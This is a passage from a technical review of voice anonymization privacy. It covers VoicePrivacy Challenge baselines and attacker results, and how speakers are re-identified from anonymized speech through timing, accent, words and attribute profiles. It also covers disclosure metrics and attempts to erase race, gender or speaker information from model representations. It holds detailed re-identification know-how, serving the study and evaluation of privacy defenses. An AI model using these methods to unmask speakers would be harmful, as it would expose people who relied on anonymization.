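The declines occurred because the earlier attacker missed much of what the systems leaked, not because the systems got worse. No English baseline now reaches 20%. Schneider and colleagues' own entry fell from 11.4% to 8.9%, below the lowest privacy threshold.

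### Four languages and an unexplained gap

The multilingual track requires one system to handle French, Spanish, English and German. Its test recordings come from audiobooks read by 18 to 42 people per language. The three baselines are:

- BM1, which takes content from HuBERT, keeps the pitch and replaces the speaker vector, much like B1.
- BM2, which transcribes the speech with Whisper and resynthesizes it using altered versions of the original pitch and loudness, along with the original durations.
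- BM3, which is the same as BM2 except that the synthesizer estimates pitch, loudness and durations from the text.

The table gives the EER for each language and the emotion recall across all four, in percent.

| | Unprotected | BM1 | BM2 | BM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 7.5 | 2.5 | 16.6 | 46.5 |
| Spanish | 4.9 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 45.7 |
| English | 4.8 | 3.7 | 8.5 | 22.7 |
| German | 11.4 | 1.6 | 12.1 | 47.3 |
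| Published average EER | 5.54 | 2.37 | 11.81 | 40.54 |
| Emotion recall (UAR) | 78.9 | 32.4 | 29.0 | 24.8 |

The published average for unprotected speech doesn't match the average of the individual language results, which is 7.1%. By either average, the attacker identified speakers more reliably after BM1 anonymized their speech than before. Miao and colleagues don't explain this, but anonymization can't have added information about the speaker that wasn't in the original recording.

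In *Restorable Multilingual Voice Anonymization via Audio Watermarking*, Zheng, Hua and Miao (2026) tested an attacker that had not adapted to BM1 and measured an average EER of 7.1% on BM1's output, compared with 4.2% on unprotected speech. BM1 therefore makes matching somewhat harder at first, but fine-tuning the attacker on BM1's output seems to more than offset this.

The difference between BM2 and BM3 is the clearest evidence that pitch, loudness and timing reveal identity. Both systems reduce the speech to text and give it a new voice, but BM3 also removes the original prosody, which raised the average EER from 11.8% to 40.5%. Removing it also left BM3's emotion recall no better than guessing.

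BM3's result for English is puzzling, because if only the text gets through, the attacker should do about as badly in English as in the other languages. Miao and colleagues give no reason for the gap. The text itself is a known leak, but it doesn't explain why English stands out. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) found that the books people read in LibriSpeech, a widely used English audiobook collection, differ so much that their content alone can identify the readers, but the French, Spanish and German recordings are audiobooks too.

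T24, another text-based system, shows a gap similar to BM3's, though smaller. Zheng and colleagues, who describe T24 as one of the top-performing 2026 entries, rebuilt it and found an EER of about 31% in English and 41% to 45% in the other languages. An attack that used only the transcripts would show how much the words contribute. Researchers would also need to check the attacker, because the voice-converted speech it trained on came from English recordings.

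### What the 2026 entries suggest so far

The organizers planned to present the results at a workshop held with Interspeech 2026 in Sydney, but they don't appear to have published a full final ranking yet. T24's scores come from Zheng and colleagues' reproduction, not from the official evaluation.

T24 also transcribes speech with Whisper, then searches for recordings by other people that express a similar emotion. It picks one of the 50 closest matches at random, and the synthesizer imitates that recording's voice and emotion. The reproduction had an average EER of 39.9%, a WER of 8.5% and a UAR of 56.5%. BM3 offers about the same privacy but has a UAR of only 24.8%, so transcribing speech doesn't have to destroy the emotion if the system conveys it separately.

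However, the emotion score may overstate how well T24 preserves emotion. T24 selects its reference recordings with emotion2vec+ large, and the challenge uses the same model to check whether the emotion survived. Likewise, T24 transcribes the speech with Whisper, which the challenge also uses to measure word errors. Tests with other models or human listeners would show how much of the advantage is real.

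Zheng and colleagues' main experiment also shows that a high EER for one attacker does not rule out identification by another. They wanted an authorized party to be able to trace anonymized recordings back to the speaker, so they reduced each person's original speaker embedding to 192 bits and hid these in T24's output as an inaudible watermark. Anyone with the watermark decoder and reference recordings could match speakers with an EER of about 1%. The usual semi-informed attacker, which did not decode the watermark, had an EER of 39.6% even after training on watermarked speech.

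## Stronger attacks on anonymized speech, and better measures of risk

The VoicePrivacy Challenge organizers define a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves, so a published equal error rate (EER) is an upper limit that a better attacker can lower. In late 2024 they reversed the contest and invited teams to attack the anonymized speech.

### Seven systems under attack

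The targets were three baselines from the 2024 challenge (B3, B4 and B5) and four entries that had reached an EER of at least 40% (T8-5, T10-2, T12-5 and T25-1). The organizers left out systems that only transcribe speech and synthesize it again (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan*, 2024). Each team received the anonymized recordings, including about 104,000 for training, and could add approved public data and pretrained models.

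In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), 11 of the 41 registered teams submitted results. The best attackers cut the equal error rate (EER) by 25% to 44%, depending on the system.

Attacks kept improving after the contest. In *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned WavLM to recognize anonymized speakers. In *DAST*, Arefeen, Miao and colleagues (2026) combined WavLM's hidden states with standard measurements of sound energy and trained their attack model in three stages. The table gives EERs in percent.

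| System | Official 2024 attacker | Top challenge attackers | Bakari and colleagues | Arefeen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3 | 20.5 | 17.5 | 15.7 |
| B4 | 30.3 | 19.6 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| B5 | 34.3 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 19.2 |
| T8-5 | 41.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| T10-2 | 40.4 | 22.5 | 32.2 | 7.0 |
| T12-5 | 42.8 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 18.9 |
| T25-1 | 42.1 | 27.8 | 24.1 | 20.8 |

The ranking also changed, with T12-5 falling from most private under the official attacker to third against the top challenge attackers. T12-5 is B5 with a smoothed pitch curve. The smoothing seemed to add more than eight points of privacy under the official attacker, but it added only 0.1 points against the top challenge attackers, and B5 did slightly better without it against the DAST attack. The smoothing evidently made the official attacker's network less accurate without removing much information about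 the speaker.

The strongest attack in the table reached 22.8% on T8-5, close to the estimate of about 24% for an attacker that can distinguish between the system's two methods.

Tomashenko and colleagues concluded that the best systems still gave moderate protection, with EERs above 25%. The later attacks have brought all seven below 23%.

### What made the attackers stronger

The official attacker uses only sound energy. When Arefeen and colleagues instead gave their network WavLM's hidden states, mixing all 24 layers with learned weights, the EER on B5 fell from 34.3% to 22.9%. Part of that drop may come from their network rather than WavLM, since its convolutional layers have twice as many channels as the official attacker's. The scores they list for sound energy match the official attacker's to two decimals, which suggests that those scores came from the narrower network.

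*Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (Franzreb, Das and colleagues, 2025) shows that enlarging the attack model can be enough to make an attack much stronger. The paper tests an anonymization system that always picks a replacement voice of the speaker's own sex. This reveals the speaker's sex and should make attacks easier, yet the EER was close to 50% in the official evaluation. When the attack model had twice as many channels, the EER on the same test data was 17% or 22%, depending on the anonymization system's settings.

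Franzreb and colleagues also checked what the larger network was learning. In one setup, a classifier could name the replacement voice from the network's embeddings 96% of the time, but the original speaker only 10% of the time. The network was mostly learning to recognize the wrong person. They then penalized it for encoding the replacement voice. On B5 with same-sex replacement voices, this lowered the EER from 17.4% to 13.9%. It didn't help when the system chose replacement voices without regard to sex. (These EERs are not comparable with those in the table, because the test includes comparisons between men and women.)

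Training on voice-converted speech helped attacks transfer between anonymization systems the most. Voice conversion changes one person's voice into another's, much as anonymization does. Arefeen and colleagues trained an attack on ordinary speech and then on about 2.6 million recordings from eight voice-conversion programs. It beat the official attacker on all seven target systems without training on output from any of them, though it still needed each system to process the candidates' reference recordings.

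Adding a tenth of the target system's training recordings was enough to beat the top challenge attackers on six of the seven systems. The paper claims all seven, but in its figures the attack is 0.2 points behind on T8-5. Limiting access to an anonymization system would therefore protect users only if it kept attackers from collecting even a modest sample of the system's output.

Oddly, for T10-2, a network trained only on the system's own output reached an EER of 24.7%, while one trained only on voice-converted speech reached 8.5%. Arefeen and colleagues suspect that some of the voice-conversion programs resemble T10-2. The mismatch between T10-2's training and test data probably also made its output less useful for training.

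An attacker who knows how a system works may not need to train a model. B1 chooses a replacement voice based on who is speaking. In *Inference Attacks for X-Vector Speaker Anonymization*, Bauer, Bao and colleagues (2025) exploit this by anonymizing recordings of every suspect and picking the suspect whose output has the speaker embedding closest to that of the target recording. They report that this outperforms trained attackers. But in their tests each speaker kept the same replacement voice across recordings, which the challenge no longer allows.

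### Rhythm, sound durations and pitch

Most anonymization systems change timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness. Bakari and colleagues tested how well people can be recognized without it. They converted more than a million recordings of celebrities to the voices of 99 other people, using a method that preserves the timing of the original speech exactly. They then trained networks to identify the original speakers from what remained, such as rhythm, accent and speaking style.

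On unprotected speech, the WavLM version of this network had an EER of 7.8%, compared with 0.4% for a version trained on unconverted voices. Cues other than timbre are enough to tell most people apart. They are also more useful after anonymization. When neither network had trained on B4's output, the one trained on converted voices had an EER of 32.0% on B4, compared with 44.5% for the one trained on unconverted voices.

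Fine-tuning on B4's output removed the difference, with EERs of 14.8% and 14.5%. Bakari and colleagues think that this training leads both networks to use the same cues. They acknowledge that some of the original timbre may have survived the conversion, so 7.8% may overstate how well the other cues identify speakers. The experiment also can't show how much each cue contributes.

Franzreb and colleagues come closer to isolating sound durations. Nearest-neighbor conversion, which copies the original timing, had an EER of 6.3%. A modified version blends the speaker's durations with predicted ones and limits how many ways it can pronounce each sound. A mild setting raised the EER to 13.6% and a stronger one to 19.1%. Both settings changed durations and pronunciation together, so their separate effects on the EER are unknown. *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization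 Attack Systems* (2025) describes an attack that represents speakers by the durations of their speech sounds in context.

A speaker's overall pitch range seems to matter less. In *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026) tried to match speakers by how often they used each pitch. This worked fairly well on original speech but mostly failed after anonymization. The comparison ignores the order of the pitches, so it would miss a distinctive melody. This result and the disappointing results for pitch smoothing make timing a more likely source of the leak than average pitch.

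### Accent

An accent can be enough to identify someone in a small group, and it survives anonymization that changes the timbre of a voice but preserves pronunciation. In *Identity Leakage Through Accent Cues in Voice Anonymisation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026) ran an accent classifier on 1,300 recordings covering 13 English accents, before and after anonymization. Random guessing would be right 7.7% of the time.

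| Speech | Accent correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 56.8% |
| B4 | 27.9% |
| B4 with a synthesizer that also receives the text | 18.4% |
| B3 | 9.8% |
| B5 | 7.7% |

B4 converts audio codec tokens and keeps much of the original pronunciation. Supplying the text probably pushes the synthesizer toward standard pronunciation. But the modified system also uses a different synthesizer, which could explain part of the improvement.

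A high recognition rate for one group doesn't show that anonymization protects that group less, because a classifier that called every recording Canadian would recognize all the Canadians while revealing nothing. Bakari and colleagues consider B5 unfair to North Americans because the classifier still recognized 56% of Canadian recordings as Canadian, but B5's overall score is exactly at chance.

Accent alone identifies speakers poorly. Matching speakers with embeddings designed to capture accent gave an EER of 44.2% on B4, compared with 32.0% for the network trained on converted voices. But none of these attackers trained on anonymized speech, so these results may underestimate how much identity information leaks.

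Another experiment with B5 produced nearly the opposite result. In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on anonymized speech and report almost perfect recovery of gender and of three broad accent groups. Training on anonymized speech may explain some of the difference, and three groups are easier to separate than 13. The replacement voices may matter more, because the researchers chose them for their gender and accent, so a classifier could have succeeded by recognizing the replacement voice. Running the same classifiers with randomly assigned replacement voices would test this explanation.

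### The words themselves

"My mum drives me to dialysis on Tuesdays" reveals the speaker's illness even when the voice is anonymized. Words can also link recordings to each other. One team in the Attacker Challenge trained an attacker on text alone, though Tomashenko and colleagues judged that it broke the rules by using an undeclared language model.

Researchers disagree about whether the benchmark can measure this risk. Chandra and colleagues leave words out of their tests because audiobook readers speak the author's sentences instead of their own. But the text can still help identify a LibriSpeech reader by showing which book they read. The benchmark may therefore exaggerate how much the text identifies speakers in this way, and miss what people reveal in ordinary conversation, when they choose their own words and mention their own lives.

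### A few attributes together

Rahman and colleagues tested whether an attacker could identify people without matching voices. They described each of 72 celebrities by gender, age band (three options), accent (29) and profession (six). Based on their true attributes, 39% of the celebrities had a unique combination, and 65% had a combination that applied to fewer than five of the 72.

Classifier errors didn't reliably restore privacy. When attributes were inferred from several recordings, the share of unique speakers fell to 32%, but the share in groups of fewer than five rose to 68%. A wrong label can move someone from a large group into a small one.

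The researchers then built a profile from a single recording and looked for an exact match among profiles inferred from other, unprotected recordings of the same 72 people. If several people matched, the attacker picked one at random. The attacker had no access to the anonymization systems. The attack identified 33% of speakers from unprotected speech and 18% to 29% from speech anonymized by four baseline systems, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. Consistent classifier mistakes can help this attack, because a person the classifier always mislabels in the same way still matches their own profile.

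Rahman and colleagues also compared the inferred profiles with the speakers' true attributes and report success rates of 38% for B3 and 42% for B5, higher than for unprotected speech. These rates are also hard to accept, because an exact match requires all four attributes to be right, and the classifiers got profession right for only 26% of B3's recordings and age right for only 36% of B5's.

Four attributes can't single out many people in a large population. They allow 2 × 3 × 29 × 6 = 1,044 combinations, so in a city of a million people an average combination would fit nearly 1,000 residents. An attacker can still use them to shorten the list of candidates before comparing any voices.

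### A search among 10,000 people

Suppose an attacker with an EER of 20% is looking for one anonymized speaker among 10,000 people. At the EER threshold, the attacker wrongly accepts about 2,000 people and has an 80% chance of accepting the right one. Each accepted person then has about one chance in 2,500 of being the speaker, up from one in 10,000, which is a gain of two bits.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the EER describes only one threshold and the attacker can choose a stricter one. Suppose that at some higher threshold the attacker accepts only 0.01% of strangers and still recognizes 10% of the speakers being sought. Most searches then fail, but in one out of ten, the list contains the right person and about one stranger. Another attacker with the same EER might recognize nobody at that threshold.

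Tsaprazlis and colleagues measured this difference on speech anonymized with B5. They gave two attackers 30 recordings of each candidate. One averaged the recordings' embeddings, and the other used only the recording most similar to the anonymized one. Their equal error rates were similar, at 36.3% and 35.1%. But at a threshold that accepted 0.01% of strangers, the averaging attacker recognized 0.18% of speakers and the other 18.8%.

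With 200 recordings per candidate, the attacker that used the closest recording had an EER of 20.8%, almost the same as in the example. At the strict threshold, it recognized 52.8% of speakers. In a search among 10,000 people, it would therefore have about an even chance of listing the right person, and would also list roughly one stranger.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues summarize the danger as a worst-case privacy loss, borrowing from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much any one person's data can change a system's output:

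ε = max{ln(TPR / FPR), ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR))}

TPR is the share of true matches that the attacker accepts, and FPR is the share of strangers the attacker accepts. At an EER of 20%, ε is ln 4, or 1.4. At the strict threshold with 200 recordings, ε is about 8.6, so the attacker is more than 5,000 times as likely to accept the right person as a stranger.

Such tests are based on the assumption that a few confident identifications are a serious breach even if most people stay hidden. They also need many comparisons. This test used about 50,000 pairs of different speakers, so a false-match rate of 0.01% means just five false matches. The researchers anonymized every recording four times. If anonymized copies of the same recording appeared both among the 200 references and in the test, some matches would have been easy for reasons unrelated to the speaker's identity.

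### Measuring disclosure in bits

An attacker can also rank all the candidates by similarity instead of setting a threshold. Similarity rank disclosure, which Bäckström and colleagues proposed, measures how much the true speaker's place in that ranking reveals. Researchers repeat the search many times and record how often the right person comes first, second and so on. If there are N candidates and the right person lands at rank k with probability p_k, the disclosure at that rank is

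ε_k = log₂(N × p_k)

If anonymization worked perfectly, every rank would have a probability of 1/N and the disclosure would be zero. A negative value means the right person lands at that rank less often than by chance.

Chandra and colleagues applied this to the seven systems with 40 candidates, using speaker-recognition networks trained on each system's output. T8-5 and T10-2 had nearly the same equal error rate (EER), about 41%. But the right person ranked first 4.6% of the time with T8-5, a disclosure of 0.9 bits out of a possible 5.3, and 69.4% of the time with T10-2, a disclosure of 4.8 bits.

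The researchers suspect that T10-2's developers left the reference recordings in the speakers' original voices. The standard test compares those references with recordings in new voices, and the mismatch would raise the EER. Chandra and colleagues pooled both sets, which avoids the mismatch but could inflate the identification rate if some comparisons involved two unprotected recordings. The DAST attack reached an EER of 7.0% using the standard comparisons, so pooling can't explain the whole leak.

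The measure assumes that the right person is among the candidates and that all candidates are equally likely beforehand. It doesn't account for how much closer the best match is than the others. It also doesn't correct for a weak attacker, as Chandra and colleagues stress. For example, T8-5's average disclosure of 0.03 bits was measured with the same kind of network as the official attacker's, which later attacks have far surpassed.

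Local Information Disclosure accounts for the strength of an attacker's evidence, which a ranking of candidates discards. *Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure* (Šterns, Drossos and colleagues, 2026) converts the attacker's similarity scores for one recording into a probability for each candidate, then calculates the privacy loss for that recording in bits. For leading 2024 systems with equal error rates of about 48%, the worst recordings had a privacy loss of up to one bit.

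One bit doubles the attacker's chance of success, from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000 in the example. That is a small increase for a single recording, and most recordings disclose less because one bit is the worst case. But ten recordings that each disclosed one independent bit would multiply the odds by about 1,000. The actual total would be lower because recordings of one person partly repeat the same clues. The method also assumes a fixed list that includes the speaker, and its probabilities are only as accurate as the calibration that converts scores into them.

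The choice of measure can change which system looks safest. *Beyond EER* (2026) compared systems on more than 3.4 million speaker-verification trials, accent prediction, and differences between demographic groups. No system was best on every measure.

### Linking and singling out

In *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization*, Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) propose two measures based on European guidance about when data count as anonymous. Linkability is an attacker's success at matching anonymized speech to the right person in a separate collection of recordings. Singling out is an attacker's success at isolating one person within the anonymized collection, even without learning their name. An attacker who isolated one patient's voice in a clinic's archive could follow that patient from call to call and look for a detail that identifies them.

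*VoxTubeS* (2026) shows how to calculate both linkability and singling-out risk. For linkability, the attacker averages the embeddings of 1, 3 or 30 anonymized recordings by one speaker and picks the closest of 20, 100 or 1,000 known people. Only the top choice counts, so a speaker whose true identity always ranks second appears perfectly safe. For singling out, the attacker succeeds if a known person's recording matches exactly one anonymized conversation above a threshold set on separate data, so the result depends on how well that threshold works for new speakers.

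The risk of re-identification rises sharply with the number of recordings per speaker. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* tested B3 and B5 against three attackers. With one recording per speaker, most speakers had a linkability close to zero. With five, the attackers linked most speakers correctly in all 55 attempts. The challenge's official EER can't show this increase because it scores one anonymized recording at a time.

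An average would also have hidden how much the risk varied between speakers. Many were almost never linked and many others almost always were, but the people in each group changed from test to test. Across 18 combinations of system, attacker and number of recordings, only five speakers were always easy to link and 166 were always hard. For most speakers, a good result against one attacker is therefore weak evidence of how they would fare against another.

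## Experiments that try to remove personal information from representations

When a probe can predict an attribute, the attribute may be encoded along one direction of the representation or spread across many. Researchers can test this by trying to remove the attribute, a process called erasure. If they remove one direction and newly trained classifiers then do no better than guessing, that direction held nearly all the recoverable information. If the classifiers still succeed, the representation also contains the attribute in other forms. Erasure could also let a company store a vector for search without storing the customer's age or accent.

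### Training a model against an attacker

In adversarial training, an encoder learns its task while a classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. The two have opposing objectives:

encoder minimizes L_task − λ L_adv

adversary minimizes L_adv

L_task measures errors on the task, L_adv measures the adversary's errors, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the encoder to increase L_adv. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets both update in the same step. It passes the representation to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the gradient going back to the encoder by −λ. Each update therefore adjusts the adversary's weights to improve its predictions and the encoder's weights to make them worse.

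Adversarial training does not guarantee that a different attacker will also fail. The adversary may fail because the attribute is gone, or because the adversary is too small or has not kept up with changes in the encoder. A fair test is to freeze the encoder and train a new attacker on its representations.

Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, showed how much the results depend on the choice of attacker. They imagined a phone that runs a speech recognizer's encoder and sends only the encoder's output to the cloud. They trained an adversary to identify 251 speakers, then trained a separate speaker-verification system and tested it on 29 other people. The table gives percentages.

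| Representation | Speakers correctly named | EER for new speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound energy and pitch | 93.1 | 5.7 | not applicable |
| Encoder trained only to transcribe | 46.3 | 23.1 | 10.9 |
| Encoder with a weak adversary | 6.4 | 22.0 | 12.5 |
| Encoder with a stronger adversary | 2.5 | 19.6 | 12.5 |

After adversarial training, the adversary could barely identify the 251 speakers it was trained on. But the verification system recognized new speakers more easily than before, and transcription got worse. An encoder can learn to confuse the voices used in training without hiding what makes voices differ in general. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have seen too few speakers, or that naming speakers is too different a task from comparing two recordings.

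### Deleting directions

Linear erasure changes the vectors after the model has computed them. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then deletes the directions that the classifier uses. If the rows of the matrix A hold the classifier's weights, each vector h becomes

new h = (I − A⁺A)h

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. A new classifier then looks for what remains, and the procedure repeats until a linear classifier can do no better than guessing.

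INLP can delete many dimensions before it removes the target information. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used it in *LEACE* to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the representations of the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, it had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than the majority baseline. Their own method, LEACE, deleted only 17 dimensions.

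LEACE relies on a theorem: a linear predictor can't improve on a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. The improvement here means a lower average loss, for any convex loss such as the log loss used to train most probes. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, LEACE removes a single direction.

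Nonlinear attackers can still tell groups apart when their averages are equal. Suppose one number in the erased vector is −1 or 1 for native speakers and −3 or 3 for non-native speakers, each equally often. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe trained with log loss gives everyone the same probability. A probe that squares the number gets 1 for native speakers and 9 for non-native speakers, so it is always right. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit LEACE, so the group averages may differ slightly among new users.

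An erased attribute may also become readable again in a later layer, like the encrypted bit in the theory section. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE layer by layer, fitting each eraser to states already altered by the earlier ones. When they removed part-of-speech information this way from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions had no measurable effect, so the model relied heavily on the information LEACE removed.

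Removing an attribute lowers accuracy only slightly on tasks that hardly need it. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier raised it to 78.1%.

Gubian and colleagues found that wav2vec 2.0 keeps voices and speech sounds nearly separate, which looks favorable for removing speaker information. By the LEACE theorem, deleting every direction in which their 40 speakers' averages differ would block linear probes trained to name those 40 people. But another person's voice might differ in directions that the deletion doesn't remove. Gubian and colleagues studied how the model arranges information and didn't train an attacker on what was left.

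### Codebooks and noise

Vector quantization forces a representation through a bottleneck. The encoder produces a vector z, and the system replaces it with the nearest entry e from a learned list, the codebook. A typical training objective is

L_task + ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

where sg means that training treats the value as a constant. The second term moves the codebook entry toward the encoder's output, and the third keeps the output close to the entry. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so training simply copies the gradient from e to z.

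When different vectors are mapped to the same token, an attacker can't tell them apart from that token alone, even with unlimited computing power. But the objective doesn't specify which differences to remove, so the tokens can still identify the speaker, as FACodec's content tokens do. B5, the anonymization system that rounds its content features to a codebook, was also much less private against improved attackers.

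Random noise can come with a much broader guarantee. A mechanism M that adds noise to a representation is differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that the noisy vector could almost as easily have come from any other input. This holds for every attribute and every attacker, including one who knows exactly how the mechanism works. If ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, an attacker choosing between two equally likely inputs can be at most 62% sure.

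Such a strong guarantee usually destroys the vector. Suppose a service shortens every vector to a length of at most 1 and adds Gaussian noise. For ε below 1, a standard formula says that noise with the following standard deviation in each number is enough:

σ = 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 19, and the noise added to a vector of 768 numbers is more than 500 times as long as the vector itself. The definition treats a change of speaker and a change of words the same way, so the noise hides the word "dialysis" as thoroughly as the voice.

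Services can choose a larger ε to keep the vector useful, but at ε = 5 the limit on the attacker's certainty is 99.3%. The guarantee also weakens when a person sends several recordings, because ten vectors with ε = 0.5 each can add up to ε = 5. Developers also use differential privacy during training, which limits what a model reveals about the people in its training data but does not protect the vectors the model later computes for users.

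### Race labels in hospital summaries

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested erasure on a language model that summarizes hospital stays. A hospital using such a model might restrict access to the clinical notes but let more people use the vectors the model computes from them. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on notes from a Boston hospital and tried to stop attackers from predicting a patient's recorded race from the vectors.

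They examined two vectors from the last layer. One was the hidden state of the prompt's final token, just before the model begins its summary. The other was the average hidden state of all the prompt's tokens, which resembles the embeddings that search systems store. They attached a linear adversary to the final token's hidden state through gradient reversal and trained only a small set of added weights.

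After training, they froze the model and fitted two new attackers, a linear probe and a network with one hidden layer. They trained the attackers on 20,000 notes and tested them on 2,500 notes from other patients. Each of the five labels (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Other) was equally common, so guessing would score 20%. The table gives the attackers' percentage accuracy on the final-token vector. ROUGE-L measures overlap with clinicians' summaries on a scale from 0 to 100.

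| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, told to stay neutral about demographics | 23.4 | 23.3 | 12.5 |
| Trained only to summarize | 23.0 | 21.9 | 14.9 |
| Weak adversary (λ = 0.02), 1,200 steps | 20.3 | 20.6 | 14.5 |
| Weak adversary (λ = 0.02), 2,000 steps | 22.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Strong adversary (λ = 0.5), 2,000 steps | 22.8 | 22.5 | 7.2 |

With the weak adversary, the attackers' accuracy fell to about chance after 1,200 steps with little harm to the summaries, but it rose again when training continued. A much stronger adversary ruined the summaries and left the attackers about as accurate as they had been without it. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend testing saved versions of the model on separate data and choosing among them, instead of assuming the last version is the safest.

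The success is modest. The linear probe started only three percentage points above chance, and each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. On the validation patients, whom the researchers used to choose this version, the linear probe scored 22.3%, compared with 22.9% for the best version without an adversary. The fall to 20.3% may therefore be partly due to luck, although a repeat with another language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, also lowered accuracy, from 23.1% to between 20.0% and 21.4%.

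The probes recovered considerably more from the averaged vector. In the same version of the model, the linear probe scored about 32% on averaged vectors, and the nonlinear probe scored between 27% and 33%, depending on the layers used. The researchers then applied a nonlinear adversary to the averaged vector. The best validation score was 30.8%, compared with 31.6% without adversarial pressure. They suggest that averaging collects clues from throughout the note, which makes them harder to suppress than clues in a single state.

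A similar test with recorded gender gave an even wider gap. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on the final token from 76.9% to 70.0%, where guessing would give 50%, but accuracy on the averaged vector stayed above 99%. The dataset includes only notes that have a section for the patient's sex, and such notes use "he" and "she" often, so an average over all the tokens almost certainly contains this information.

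The researchers also tried INLP on stored final-token vectors. Deleting 100 dimensions lowered the linear probe's accuracy from 21.4% to 21.2% and the nonlinear probe's from 21.6% to 21.4%. They conclude that this kind of removal mainly affects linear probes. But all these scores are so close to chance that the experiment can't show whether a nonlinear trace survived.

The finished summaries revealed more about race than the protected vector did. A text classifier correctly predicted the recorded race from the model's summaries 29.9% of the time, and did about equally well on summaries written by clinicians. Fewer than 1% of the model's summaries named a racial or ethnic group, so most of the clues must come from something else, perhaps the illnesses, medications and social history they describe. Erasing race from the vector does little to protect people if whoever receives it can also read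 the summary.

### Gender, age and accent in speaker embeddings

Erasing an attribute from a speaker embedding is harder, because the embedding is meant to tell people apart. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) used English recordings from 11,209 volunteers. It trained an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same recording, and added one adversary each for gender, three age groups and five accents. The table gives the results in percent.

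| Strength λ | Gender, linear probe | Gender, nonlinear probe | Age, nonlinear probe | Accent, nonlinear probe | Speaker verification EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 89.7 | 91.0 | 44.8 | 30.3 | not listed |
| 1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 46.6 | 41.2 | 31.1 |
| 2 | 80.9 | 76.5 | 47.5 | 41.2 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 40.1 |

(The published gender figures for two weaker settings exactly repeat the baseline results, so they are left out here.)

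Gender became harder to predict, while age and accent became easier for the nonlinear probe to predict, in some cases only slightly. Speaker verification became much less accurate, with its equal error rate (EER) rising from 23.8% at the weakest setting to 40.1% at the strongest. Olijslager and colleagues think that gradient reversal mainly suppresses attributes that a linear probe can detect, and that verification depends heavily on gender. The second claim is plausible, since a system that can't use gender must rely on other features to tell men from women.

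Accuracy is a poor measure of how much personal information remains in this dataset's representations. Men make up 80% of the speakers, so always answering "male" would be right about 80% of the time if the test recordings have a similar mix. Always naming the most common group would likewise score about 56% for age and 51% for accent, better than any of the probes. The researchers adjusted their training for the imbalance, which can lower accuracy even when a probe has learned something. Unweighted average recall would show more clearly how much information remained.

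They also tried a bottleneck that splits each embedding into two branches. One branch learns to hold the demographic attributes, and adversarial training aims to remove those attributes from the other, which the service would keep. A penalty limits how much the two branches vary together. In the kept branch, accuracy at predicting gender fell to between 58% and 70%, but equal error rates for speaker verification were between 41% and 69%, which made the branch useless for verification.

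A defense can appear successful because the probe used to test it is broken. In a check on a second dataset, the nonlinear gender probe scored exactly 53.43% at all five strengths, with no variation between runs, so it almost certainly predicted the same gender for every recording. The simpler linear probe reached 61.8% at the weakest strength.

### When the task overlaps with the attribute

If an attribute is correlated with what a service needs to know, even a perfect method for removing every trace of the attribute will also remove some of the information the service needs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear erasure. In its medical example, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat a collapsed lung.

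Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without. Suppose also that the erasure has worked within each diagnosis, so that a tube makes no difference to the average embedding of patients with the same diagnosis. Call the average m₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for the others. The averages for patients with and without a tube are then

with a tube: 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀

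without a tube: 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀

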